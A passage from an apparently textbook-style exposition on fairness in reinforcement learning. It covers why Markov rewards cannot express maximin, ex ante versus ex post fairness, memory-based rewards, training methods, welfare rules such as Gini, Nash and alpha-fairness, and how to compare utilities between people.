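To see why, we can count how often we expect a policy to take each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The policy's expected return from any Markov reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each person's expected return is therefore linear in the frequencies, and so is the expected return from the single reward. The rule ranks two policies equally if each person has the same expected return under both, so the expected return from the single reward must depend only on the individual expected returns. As in Harsanyi's theorem (section 4), a linear quantity that depends only on other linear quantities must be a weighted sum of them, apart from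 a constant.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't directly cover this case because it assumes a finite set of outcomes and a group that ranks every lottery over them. A reinforcement learning environment can have infinitely many histories, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's result can fail under these conditions, so they needed a separate proof.

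Maximin is not a weighted sum, so a Markov reward usually can't express it. Skalse and Abate allow one exception, when the same person has the lowest expected return under every policy. For example, if Ida already had five hours of tutoring before the program started, Tom would be worst off whatever the program did, and a reward of 1 for choosing Tom would rank all policies correctly.

This exception is slightly too narrow. A Markov reward also works if everyone who is ever worst off ranks all policies the same way. Suppose one of a company's two shareholders owns twice as many shares as the other. The larger shareholder is worse off under policies expected to lose money, and the smaller one is worse off under policies expected to make money. But both rank policies by expected profit, so rewarding profit gives the maximin ranking.

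The same theorem applies to other familiar ideas about justice. Rawls gives basic liberties strict priority over income (section 3). If we measured each by its own reward function, a Markov reward couldn't express this priority, except in trivial cases such as when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate show that, with similar exceptions, a Markov reward also can't express the rule of maximising one quantity once another has reached a threshold. This rule resembles the guaranteed-minimum principle that most groups chose in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments (section 3).

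### Ranking every policy or picking one

The theorem requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, but it is often easier to make one fair policy optimal. Suppose we add the day to the tutoring program's state and give the program a reward of 1 for choosing Ida on the first day and 1 for choosing Tom on the second. "Ida, then Tom" is now the only optimal policy, with a return of 2, and it is fair by either standard.

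But the rest of the ranking is wrong. "Tom, then Ida" is just as fair but has a return of 0, while always choosing Ida has a return of 1. When training falls short of the optimum, as it often does (section 2), this reward could lead the program to choose an unfair policy over a fair one. Skalse and Abate focus on complete rankings for this reason.

Some policies can't be the only optimal policy under any Markov reward. If a policy that randomises between two actions is optimal under a Markov reward, then always taking either action is optimal too. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The daily coin toss is another example. It is the best policy for a tutoring program with only one state, under both kinds of maximin, but any Markov reward that makes it optimal also makes always choosing Ida optimal.

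### Changing the scale of the return

The milder rules in section 6 apply a function such as the square root to each person's utility. Over time, we would apply it to each person's whole return. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that a Markov reward can't express this either.

The theorem concerns two Markov rewards whose returns, G₁ and G₂, rank all histories in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, then

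G₁ = b·G₂ + a

for some positive b and some a. Only such affine changes are possible, so no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another reward's return, unless that return never varies. The reason is easy to see with tutoring. If Ida's second hour should count for less than her first, the reward for an hour depends on whether she has already had one.

The proof needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 because it mixes two kinds of step in every possible proportion. With a factor of 0.5, the first step has half the total weight, the second a quarter, and so on. We can then give the first kind any share of the weight from 0% to 100% by choosing which steps belong to it. With a factor of 0.4, the first step has 60% of the weight, so neither kind can have a share between 40% and 60%.

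Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs this condition, but it does need some condition of this kind. Suppose the discount factor is 0.1 and three actions have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The first step at which two histories differ always determines which has the higher return, because all later steps together carry only about a ninth as much weight. Changing the 0.5 to 0.4 therefore leaves every history in the same order, even though the new rewards aren't an affine transformation of the old ones. This exception makes little difference in practice, since designers usually choose a discount factor of 0.9 or more.

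### Adding a memory

Now let the state of the tutoring program include how many hours each person has had. We can define each day's reward as the increase in the lower of the two totals.

| Choices | Reward on day 1 | Reward on day 2 | Return | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, Ida | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ida, Tom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tom, Ida | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tom, Tom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return of each history is its lower total, so the expected return of any policy is its ex post maximin value. That value is ½ for the daily coin toss and 1 for taking turns. Bowling and colleagues use the same idea in the history-dependent reward from section 2, but here the program needs to store only the totals, not the whole history.

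*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this form for rules that give more weight to lower totals, such as the rule in section 6 with weights of ¾ and ¼. In the paper's example, the agent can give one more unit to either of two people. It should help the second person if they already have 10 and 2 units, and the first if they have 2 and 10. The best action therefore depends on the totals, even when the environment is otherwise in the same state.

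With discounting, the agent has to rescale its memory of past rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a record of past rewards, called *stock*, to the state, with one entry per person if necessary. The agent divides the stock by the discount factor γ after each step, because earlier rewards carry more weight than later ones and must therefore grow relative to the next reward.

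They prove that a Markov reward on the enlarged state can express the expected value of a function f of the returns if f satisfies

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for every c, where α is a positive constant, at most 1, and below 1 if γ is. If the process can run forever, small changes in the returns must also make only proportionately small changes in f. The minimum meets both conditions. Multiplying every total by γ multiplies the minimum by γ, and if no total changes by more than some amount, neither does the minimum. The reward then simplifies to

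min(stock + new rewards) − min(stock).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the program chooses Ida on the first day. The reward is 0, and the stock becomes (1, 0)/0.9, or about (1.11, 0). If the program then chooses Tom, the minimum rises from 0 to 1, so the reward is 1, or 0.9 after discounting. This equals the smaller of the two discounted returns, which are 1 for Ida and 0.9 for Tom.

Skalse and Abate mention another way around their Theorem 2. If an environment branches like a tree, so that the agent can reach each state by only one route, each state determines the path that led to it, and a Markov reward can express any transformation of the return. They object that designing such a reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward wouldn't work in other environments. The reward based on stock doesn't have this drawback, because its formula is the same in every environment.

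### When to measure fairness

So far, we have judged a history by what people have at the end. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that we often need to judge it along the way. They imagine two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines to two countries, A and B, over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. The table gives the cumulative deliveries to A and B in thousands.

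| Month | A first, then B | Equal shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 0) | (10, 10) |
| 2 | (40, 0) | (20, 20) |
| 3 | (40, 20) | (30, 30) |
| 4 | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |

Both plans end with 40,000 vaccines in each country, so they are equal in what Alamdari and colleagues call *long-term fairness*. But if early vaccines save lives, the second plan seems fairer. *Periodic fairness* reflects this because it depends on the totals at regular intervals, such as every month. If we average the lower total over the four months, the first plan scores 15 and the second scores 25. *Anytime fairness* depends on the totals at every step, and *bounded fairness* depends on the totals whenever some condition holds, such as after every million vaccines.

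The reward depends on when we check the totals. To maximise the sum of the monthly minimums, we would reward the agent each month with the lower total, not the increase in it. To judge a plan by its worst month, we would also need the agent to remember the lowest monthly minimum so far. Alamdari and colleagues score a policy by averaging the scores of its histories, so applying their method to maximin gives an ex post rule.

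Taking the minimum each month also discards who was worst off. We might think that an advantage for A in one month makes up for an earlier advantage for B, but a list of minimums wouldn't show whether this had happened. Alamdari and colleagues therefore allow rules that depend on the whole sequence of totals.

### The cost of remembering

Keeping running totals can take a lot of memory in a long process. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track how everyone is doing only if there are finitely many possible lists of results and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute which list a history leads to. Running totals in an endless process don't meet the first condition because they have no upper limit. Alamdari and colleagues add that a policy may not run long enough to exhaust the memory.

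Even a finite memory can be too large to learn from. Suppose five people each receive between 0 and 1 at every step, and the agent records each person's total to the nearest unit. After 1,000 steps, each total has about 1,000 possible values, so there are about 1,000⁵, or a million billion, combinations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proves that the number of values per person grows in proportion to the length of the process, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people.

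One proposal is for the agent to gradually forget past amounts. At each step, it multiplies each person's total by a number below 1, such as 0.9, before adding the new amounts. If each new amount is at most 1, no total can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the process lasts, so this example has only about 10⁵ (100,000) combinations of totals.

Kumar and Yeoh also argue that forgetting is sometimes fairer. In one of their examples, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. If the agent remembers everything and each step benefits one person by 1, it will serve only Bob for the next ten steps. This seems unfair to Alice, because nobody else was there when she received her share. With a factor of 0.9, Bob's remembered benefits catch up with Alice's after five steps.

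Forgetting needs less memory than ex post maximin, but it also changes the rule, because the agent starts treating Bob and Alice as equals when Bob still has only five units and Alice has ten. Stock divides past rewards by 0.9, whereas forgetting multiplies them by 0.9. Forgetting is reasonable if old inequalities should matter less, but that is a moral judgement that limited memory doesn't justify.

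The agent can use less memory without changing the rule. Alamdari and colleagues tested one memory that records only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, which is enough to work out how much the minimum increases at each step. These gaps stay small if the agent benefits people in turn, but they can grow without limit if it keeps favouring the same person.

### What no memory can do

Under another policy, the tutoring program tosses a coin on the first day and gives both hours to the winner. Ida and Tom each expect one hour, so the ex ante maximin value is 1, compared with 0 for always choosing Ida or always choosing Tom.

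Even if the program remembers everything and its reward can depend on the whole history in any way, the expected return from the single toss is the average of the returns from choosing Ida twice and choosing Tom twice. As with the scholarship coin in section 5, that average can't be higher than both returns. So no reward function can rank the single toss above both of the other policies, although ex ante maximin does.

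This argument works for any reward because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of histories. A designer could make a public coin toss part of the history and reward the program for respecting it, as in section 5, but the same problem would arise if the program chose at random between two policies. If neither the policy nor the environment involved chance, the two kinds of maximin would agree, and a reward with memory could express both.

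Ávila Pires and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule for ranking distributions of returns is not an expected utility, no reward can express it, even with stock added to the state. A designer can still find the best policy under some of these rules. One of them treats any chance of a negative return as unacceptable and all such chances as equally bad. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to find the best policy under this rule in a process of fixed length without discounting. Their method works backwards from the end and tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of its average.

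Working backwards requires a condition called *indifference to mixtures*. If one policy is at least as good as another from every starting state, it must also be at least as good from a random one. Ex ante maximin violates this condition because it ranks the scholarship toss above the small grants before the toss, but ranks the grants higher whichever way the coin lands (section 5). Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that for any rule that violates the condition, there is an environment in which choosing the best next step and then following an optimal plan gives a policy that isn't optimal.

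The two kinds of maximin are easy to confuse when designing a reward. Siddique and colleagues say they aim to maximise the welfare of people's expected returns, which is an ex ante goal, and argue that maximising expected welfare can't guarantee fairness. But the rewards in their theorem add up to the change in welfare over each history, so an agent that maximises them maximises expected welfare, which is the ex post goal. They treat the two goals as equivalent, which is correct only in special cases, such as when there is no randomness.

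With weights of ¾ and ¼, for instance, the coin toss for the scholarship scores 5 on the stated goal and 2.5 on the goal the reward expresses. The small grants score 4 on both. An agent that maximised the reward would choose the grants, although the toss scores higher on the stated goal.

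## How can an agent be trained to follow maximin?

A training program can find a fair policy by keeping a separate reward for each person, calculating each person's expected return under a policy, and searching for the policy that makes the lowest of these returns as high as possible. It can do this even though no single reward function ranks every policy by its lowest expected return (section 7). For ex ante maximin, this is a standard optimisation problem.

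### A linear program for the worst-off person

Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give a method for processes of fixed length. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. Person i's expected return is

Jᵢ = Σ xₜ(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a),

where the sum covers every step, state and action. The method looks for the values of xₜ(s, a) that make a number z as large as possible, on the condition that z ≤ Jᵢ for every person. Since z can't exceed anyone's expected return, its largest possible value is the highest minimum that any policy can achieve.

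The probabilities must also describe something the agent could do. At the first step, the probabilities for each state must add up to the chance of starting in that state. At every later step, they must add up to the chance of arriving there from the step before. Suppose the can-collecting robot from section 1 starts with a high battery and searches half the time, and each search has a 40% chance of leaving the battery low. The probabilities for the low-battery state at step 2 must then add up to 0.2. If the solution assigns 0.15 to waiting and 0.05 to recharging, the robot should wait 75% of the time when its battery is low at step 2.

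All these conditions are linear, so this is a *linear program*, which ordinary software can solve. The scholarship problem has one step and one state. If the foundation chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the program maximises z subject to

z ≤ 10a + 4c (Ida), z ≤ 10b + 4c (Tom), a + b + c = 1.

The solution is a = b = ½ and z = 5, which is the coin toss M. This is consistent with section 7, because a reward function supplies only one linear expression, while the program takes the lowest of several.

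Maximin depends only on the return of the worst-off, so the program may have several solutions, some of them wasteful. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang and Shah, 2014) deals with this by adding a tiny multiple of the average return to the minimum, so that (2, 9, 9) scores higher than (2, 2, 2).

The solution needs less memory than ex post maximin but more randomness. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) proves that, for endless processes with discounting, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. The agent therefore needs no record of what people have received, but it may have to choose at random.

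The best policy can also depend on where the process starts. In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that gives a reward of 1 to one of two people at every step. If Ida receives an extra reward of 1 before the choices begin and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent should choose her about 44% of the time after that. But if the agent worked out its policy afresh after Ida's head start, it would choose each person half the time. This is the conflict between plans and later preferences described in section 5.

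### An opponent that shifts the weights

The linear program requires known probabilities and a manageable number of states, and most reinforcement learning problems have neither. An equivalent formulation as a game is more practical. It uses the fact that the lowest of several numbers is also their lowest weighted average, since we can put all the weight on the smallest. If the weights λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, then

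maxπ minᵢ Jᵢ(π) = maxπ minλ (λ₁J₁(π) + … + λₙJₙ(π)).

The agent chooses a policy π to raise the weighted sum, and an opponent, which is part of the training program, lowers it by moving weight to whoever is doing worst. While the weights stay fixed, the agent has an ordinary reward, λ₁R₁ + … + λₙRₙ, so existing algorithms can train it.

The scholarship example shows what the weights can and can't do.

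| Weights (Ida, Tom) | A | B | C | M | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | A |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A, B and M tie |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | B |

The opponent does best with weights of one half each, which limit the agent to 5. M is optimal at these weights, but so are A and B, which each leave one candidate with nothing. Any other weights make A or B the only best option. A designer who kept only the final weights therefore could not tell the fair policy from the two unfair ones.

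The fair policy is the average of the agent's choices over the whole game. Suppose the opponent always puts all the weight on the candidate who has received less so far, starting with Ida. The agent then chooses A, B, A, B and so on, and Ida and Tom each receive 5 per round on average. The agent's policy in the last round is still A or B, so the designer should average the probabilities xₜ(s, a) over all the rounds to get M.

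Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a game of this kind works even if the agent has to learn how the environment behaves as it goes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average shortfall from the best possible minimum after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

This result compares the best possible minimum with the lowest total over all the rounds, so alternating between A and B counts as perfectly fair after every second round. If we instead take the minimum in each round, the same sequence falls short by 5 every time. Mandal and Gan have another algorithm for this stricter standard, which keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and, in each round, follows the policy that would be fairest under the most favourable model.

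The tie in the table arises because the fairest policy is random. If each small grant were worth 6 instead of 4, C would have a value of 6 at equal weights and would beat A and B. Cousins and colleagues use a similar example to warn that an agent exploring by acting for one person at a time may rarely try a compromise that is nobody's first choice.

The game can also save computing time. In 2014, Zhang and Shah started with a few policies and people, and added others only when they would help one side. On a problem with four agents and 20 resources, the linear program took 22 minutes. The game, combined with some approximations, took 35 seconds, and its lowest return was about 4% below the optimum.

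### Large jumps and small steps

Some standard training methods fail on this problem, including *policy iteration*, which repeatedly evaluates the current policy and then switches to the best choice at each step, assuming that the current policy will apply afterwards. Suppose an agent gives 1 to Ida or Tom at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and its current policy always chooses Ida. Ida can then expect 9 from future steps and Tom nothing, so the fairest choice now is Tom. The method therefore switches to always choosing Tom, and the next update switches back. Cousins and colleagues show that policy iteration alternates forever if the discount factor is at least one half.

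*Policy gradient* methods avoid such jumps by changing the probability of each action gradually. Suppose the foundation chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. The update raises p when it is below one half, because Ida is then worse off, and lowers p when it is above one half, because Tom is then worse off. With small enough steps, p stays close to one half, so the trained policy is close to M.

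An agent can also pursue maximin without distributing anything itself. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) trains a mediator that decides which of several self-interested agents acts first. In its example, one player prefers a film and the other a ballet, but both would rather go together than apart. Whoever leads gets their favourite, worth 2 to them and 1 to the other player. After ten rounds, the totals are 20 and 10 if the same player always leads, or 15 each if they take turns. The mediator also tracks past rewards, so it can encourage agents to lead fairly by letting fair leaders lead again.

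### Gini, Nash and alpha-fairness

Researchers often train agents on rules that favour the badly off less strictly than maximin does. Three common ones are the generalized Gini function, which includes maximin as a special case; Nash welfare, which is a single milder rule; and alpha-fairness, which includes Nash welfare and approaches maximin as alpha increases.

The *generalized Gini function* sorts the expected returns from lowest to highest, J₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ J₍ₙ₎, and gives the lower ones more weight:

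G = w₁J₍₁₎ + w₂J₍₂₎ + … + wₙJ₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ.

The weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the average, and weights of 1, 0, …, 0 give maximin. As each weight becomes far larger than the next, the ranking approaches leximin. Siddique and colleagues (2020) made each weight half of the one before, so the weights for four people are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean from section 5, named after the mathematician John Nash:

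N = (J₁ × J₂ × … × Jₙ)^(1/n).

*Alpha-fairness* connects the average, Nash welfare and maximin through one parameter, α:

Wα = ((J₁^(1−α) + … + Jₙ^(1−α))/n)^(1/(1−α)).

This is the power mean from section 6 with r = 1 − α. It gives the average at α = 0 and Nash welfare at α = 1, and it approaches the minimum as α goes to infinity.

All three can be understood as ways of shifting weight between people. To improve a policy slightly, a gradient method takes a weighted sum of the improvements to each person's expected return. Under the Gini function, a person's weight depends on their rank. Under alpha-fairness, it is proportional to 1/Jᵢ^α, so someone with half another person's expected return has the same weight when α = 0, twice the weight when α = 1 and 1,024 times when α = 10. Maximin gives all the weight to the worst-off person.

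Many researchers write alpha-fairness as a sum of Jᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), without the outer power. Both versions rank every list of returns in the same order, so the choice between them doesn't affect which policy is best when we apply the rule to expected returns. If we instead apply it to each history and then average, the best policy can depend on the version, as it did for "both or neither" in section 6.

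### Which rule do the axioms favour?

Mandal and Gan try to choose between these rules by listing four conditions that a fair ranking of policies should meet. Under *Pareto optimality*, a policy is better than another if it raises one person's expected return without lowering anyone else's. *Anonymity* requires that the ranking not depend on who gets which return. *Continuity* requires that if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is as good as the middle one.

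The fourth condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality*, requires the comparison of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each person's expected returns under them. Suppose one policy gives Ida and Tom expected returns of (2, 6) and another gives (4, 4). If we multiply Ida's returns by 10, the policies give (20, 6) and (40, 4). Each person's ratio is unchanged, so the ranking must stay the same. Maximin reverses the ranking, because the lowest returns are 2 and 4 before the change but 6 and 4 after it. Nash welfare ranks the second policy higher both times.

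| Rule | Pareto optimality | Anonymity | Only ratios matter | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Mandal and Gan prove that Nash welfare is the only rule that meets all four conditions, apart from rules that rank policies the same way. The result requires everyone's expected return to be above zero. If Ida's is zero, Nash welfare is zero whatever Tom gets, so raising his return doesn't improve the policy's ranking.

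Maximin's failure of Pareto optimality is easy to repair with the tie-breaker from 2014, which turns it into a kind of Gini function. Maximin's conflict with the ratio condition is deeper. The condition is attractive when we can't compare the units of different people's rewards, because under it changing one person's units makes no difference. But if the numbers measure how well off people are on a common scale, the condition makes us ignore the information that maximin uses. It implies that rising from 1 to 2 counts for as much as rising from 100 to 200, which someone who wants to give priority to the worst-off has little reason to accept.

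Mandal and Gan also prove that a policy that maximises Nash welfare protects the worst-off to some extent, because it gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would expect under the maximin policy. This bound can be almost exact. Suppose one option gives Ida and Tom 1 each, and another gives Ida nothing and Tom 101. Maximin selects the first option. Choosing the second option 49.5% of the time maximises Nash welfare. Ida's expected return is then 0.505, just over half of what she gets under maximin, and Tom's is 50.5.

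### The dispute over the order of averaging

Researchers still disagree about whether to apply these rules to expected returns or to each history. In 2015, Zhang and Shah distinguished maximising the "minimum expected utility" (ex ante maximin) from maximising the "expected minimum utility" (ex post maximin), and thought each suited different tasks. A cloud computing customer mostly cares about average service, so the ex ante rule is suitable. An assembly line is only as fast as its slowest work cell, so the minimum in each run matters.

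Zhang and Shah had an exact method only for the ex ante rule, but it also gives bounds on the best ex post value. That value is at most the best ex ante value, and at least the ex post value of the ex ante solution. If these bounds are close, the ex ante solution is nearly optimal by both standards. In the scholarship example, the bounds are 5 and 0, too far apart to give a good estimate of the true value, 4. Zhang and Shah also worried that it may be unethical to toss a coin for critical medical equipment, although many people think a hospital should allocate a kidney this way (section 5).

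Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for judging each history. Their example resembles the choice between the scholarship toss and the small grants. The toss has the higher Nash welfare if we average first, but somebody gets nothing every time. They don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run.

This choice makes the problem harder to solve. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This is true even when the environment has no randomness, because the problem includes dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently. Applying Nash welfare to expected returns avoids this difficulty.

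In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues took the opposite side, arguing that maximising expected welfare can't guarantee fairness, although the reward in their own theorem does exactly that (section 7). They reason that the welfare function isn't linear, but this only shows that the two orders of averaging give different results. If the expected minimum is at least 4, everyone's expected return is also at least 4, so the ex post rule does guarantee each person something. It doesn't find the highest possible guarantee, which is 5 in the scholarship example.

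*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, September 2026) studies a platform that coordinates many participants, such as taxi drivers. It proves that if all the participants are interchangeable, fairness ex ante, meaning fairness in expected returns, does not reduce the total return. We can take any policy that maximises the total and assign the participants to its roles at random. The total stays the same and everyone has the same expected return, so no other policy can rank higher under any of a broad class of rules that includes maximin.

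This works like Diamond's coin, but on a large scale. If the original policy gives half the drivers all the profitable trips, shuffling the names gives every driver an equal chance of being in that half, but each run may be as unequal as before. Under ex post maximin, this would not be an improvement. In the scholarship example, the small grants would be the better choice under ex post maximin, even though the total would be 8 instead of 10.

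*Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, September 2026) treats both orders as legitimate and measures how well a planner can do under each. The planner could be an agency that divides a relief budget among n communities. It learns one community at a time how much good the money would do there, and it must decide on each share before seeing the next community. The paper compares the agency with a "prophet" who knows all the values in advance.

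With the ex ante version of alpha-fairness, the agency can achieve at least half of the prophet's welfare, whatever the value of α. With the ex post version and any α above 1, it can guarantee only 1/n of the prophet's welfare, where n is the number of communities. For ten communities that is 10%, which the agency could achieve by dividing the budget equally. To equalise the results in every run, it would have to hold back the right amount for later communities where money does little good, and it doesn't know whether there will be any.

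The guarantee of one half applies when the agency knows the probabilities. If it has only past data, the ex ante guarantee also falls to 1/n for any α above 1, however large the sample. This matters for trained agents because they usually learn from data.

These results help to show when the choice of order matters, though they don't settle which order is fair. If the same people go through many independent rounds, the difference shrinks relative to what each person can expect. With two hours of tutoring and a coin toss for each, the expected lower total was half of what each person could expect (section 7). With 100 hours, the expected lower total is about 46 hours, and each person can expect 50. But if a decision happens only once, or each run affects different people, a person who loses has no later rounds to make up for it. In those cases, a designer has to decide whether an equal chance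 is enough.

### What fairness costs

In a simple 2014 experiment, Zhang and Shah measured how much following maximin reduces the total return. They had four agents in a factory share 20 resources, and compared a policy that maximised the total return with one that followed maximin.

| Policy | Returns of the four agents | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 117, 184, 291, 444 | 117 | 1,036 |
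| Maximin with tie-breaker | 251, 251, 251, 251 | 251 | 1,002 |

Maximin more than doubled the lowest return and reduced the total by only about 3%, but the agent that had been best off lost more than 40% of its return.

The 2026 experiments by Siddique and colleagues had less encouraging results. In one task, an agent gathers four crops on a small grid. Melons, for example, are valuable but grow back slowly, while wheat is worth little and grows back quickly. Each crop stands for one user, and a fair agent should harvest all four. As baselines, they trained three widely used learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, to maximise the total. They compared these with versions trained on the generalized Gini function and with "shaped" versions, which they adjusted only after ordinary training.

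Shaping leaves the trained policy π unchanged but adds a second network that scores each action's contribution to fairness, given what each user has received so far. If Q(a) is the score of action a, the new probability of that action is proportional to

π(a) × exp(Q(a)/β),

where a smaller β gives fairness more influence. The table shows average returns.

| Agent | Total | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
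|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, shaped | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO, Gini training | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| A2C, shaped | 695 | 0.02 | 625 |
| A2C, Gini training | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 506 |
| DQN, shaped | 639 | 0.22 | 574 |
| DQN, Gini training | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |

Of the three Gini-trained agents, only PPO substantially improved the result for the lowest crop, and its total was 31% below that of ordinary PPO. The improvement was also unreliable, with an average of 52 and a standard deviation of 28. The other two agents almost completely neglected at least one crop, so training with a fair objective doesn't ensure a fair policy.

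Shaping raised the total for all three algorithms and spread the harvest a little more evenly, but it made almost no progress by the maximin standard. This may be because shaping multiplies the original probabilities. If the trained policy takes an action 1% of the time and the fairness score multiplies its weight by 7 relative to the alternatives, the agent still takes it only about 7% of the time.

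Shaping did better in a second task, protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat. The shaped agents had the most balanced populations and the highest minimum of all the methods, and their totals were competitive. How much fairness lowers the total therefore depends heavily on the task. The loss was small in the factory, where moving resources between agents hardly changed the total, and large on the grid, where tending a poor crop left less time for a valuable one.

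Fan and colleagues tested whether a fixed weighted sum could work with well-chosen weights. Their agent was a taxi driver serving several routes, some much longer than others, with a separate reward for each route. They searched for the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare and compared the result with their own method, which keeps a running total of the rewards for each route and chooses the action with the highest estimated Nash welfare overall.

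The weighted sum had the highest average return but the lowest Nash welfare of all the methods, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. The paper's method had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest average return. Removing only the running totals from its action selection lowered both scores.

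## How can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

So far, we have assumed that Ida's and Tom's utilities are on the same scale. But a person's preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of their scale (section 1), and maximin's recommendation depends on which zero and unit we choose for each person.

### Three scales, three answers

Suppose the foundation can give Ida the scholarship (A), give both candidates equal small grants (C), or give both candidates grants, with the larger one going to Ida (D). The table shows one fixed set of utilities for Ida and three ways of writing Tom's.

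| Option | Original (Ida, Tom) | Tom's plus 7 | Tom's doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, 7) | (10, 0) |
| D | (6, 3) | (6, 10) | (6, 6) |
| C | (4, 4) | (4, 11) | (4, 8) |
| Maximin selects | C | A | D |

In every column, Tom prefers C to D and D to A, and he would accept the same gambles among them. But maximin selects a different option in each column. Under D, Tom is worst off on the original scale, Ida is worst off when we add 7, and the two are equal when we double.

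The ranking by sum, in contrast, depends on the size of each person's unit but not on where their zero is. On the original scale, the totals for A, D and C are 10, 9 and 8. Adding 7 to Tom's utilities raises every total by 7, so A stays first. Doubling his utilities instead changes the totals to 10, 12 and 12, and A falls from first to last.

### What each rule has to compare

*On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) treats principles for judging welfare as limits on information. Each principle excludes some kind of information, so a judgement must stay the same when only that information changes. We can classify rules for ranking a group's options in this way, by asking which changes to people's utility scales leave the rankings unchanged.

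| What we can compare | Changes of scale that must not matter | Sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A different zero and unit for each person | No | No |
| Units | A different zero for each person, the same change of unit for all | Yes | No |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | No | Yes |
| Units and levels | The same change of zero and unit for everyone | Yes | Yes |

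If levels are comparable, we can tell whether Ida is better off than Tom, and if units are comparable, we can tell whether she gains more than he loses. If only levels are comparable, we could just as well use the square roots of everyone's original utilities. Maximin would still select C, but the option with the highest sum would change from A to D.

Preferences alone don't give us levels or units of utility that we can compare between people. We can still say that one option is better when everyone prefers it, but most real choices help some people and harm others. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no way of combining people's rankings meets a short list of modest-looking conditions. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, takes this to mean that a satisfactory voting rule must use comparisons between people.

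Under uncertainty, both kinds of maximin use averages as well as levels, so taking square roots of the utilities can change the result. But if von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measure how well off people are, two matching points are enough to fix the whole scale. If Ida's 0 is as good as Tom's 0 and her 10 is as good as his 10, every number in between matches too.

Some rules for combining utilities can't be used even when both levels and units are comparable between people. Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues in this case. The geometric mean, for example, needs a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility can reverse how it ranks two outcomes (section 6).

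### Ways to set the scale

The simplest remedy is to set each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. For options A, D and C, Ida's utilities become 1, 1/3 and 0, and Tom's become 0, 3/4 and 1. All three columns of the first table give these numbers, so maximin now always selects D.

One objection is that the answer depends on which options are available. Suppose the foundation could also give Tom the scholarship (B), with original utilities of (0, 10). Each person's utilities now run from 0 to 10, so D becomes (0.6, 0.3) and C becomes (0.4, 0.4). Adding B makes maximin switch from D to C, even though it doesn't select B. We could avoid this by using the best and worst outcomes a person could ever face, regardless of which options are available.

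The more basic objection remains that the remedy assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose Ida can't go to university without the scholarship, while Tom's parents would pay his fees and he would spend the money on a car. Winning still counts as 1 and losing as 0 for both of them.

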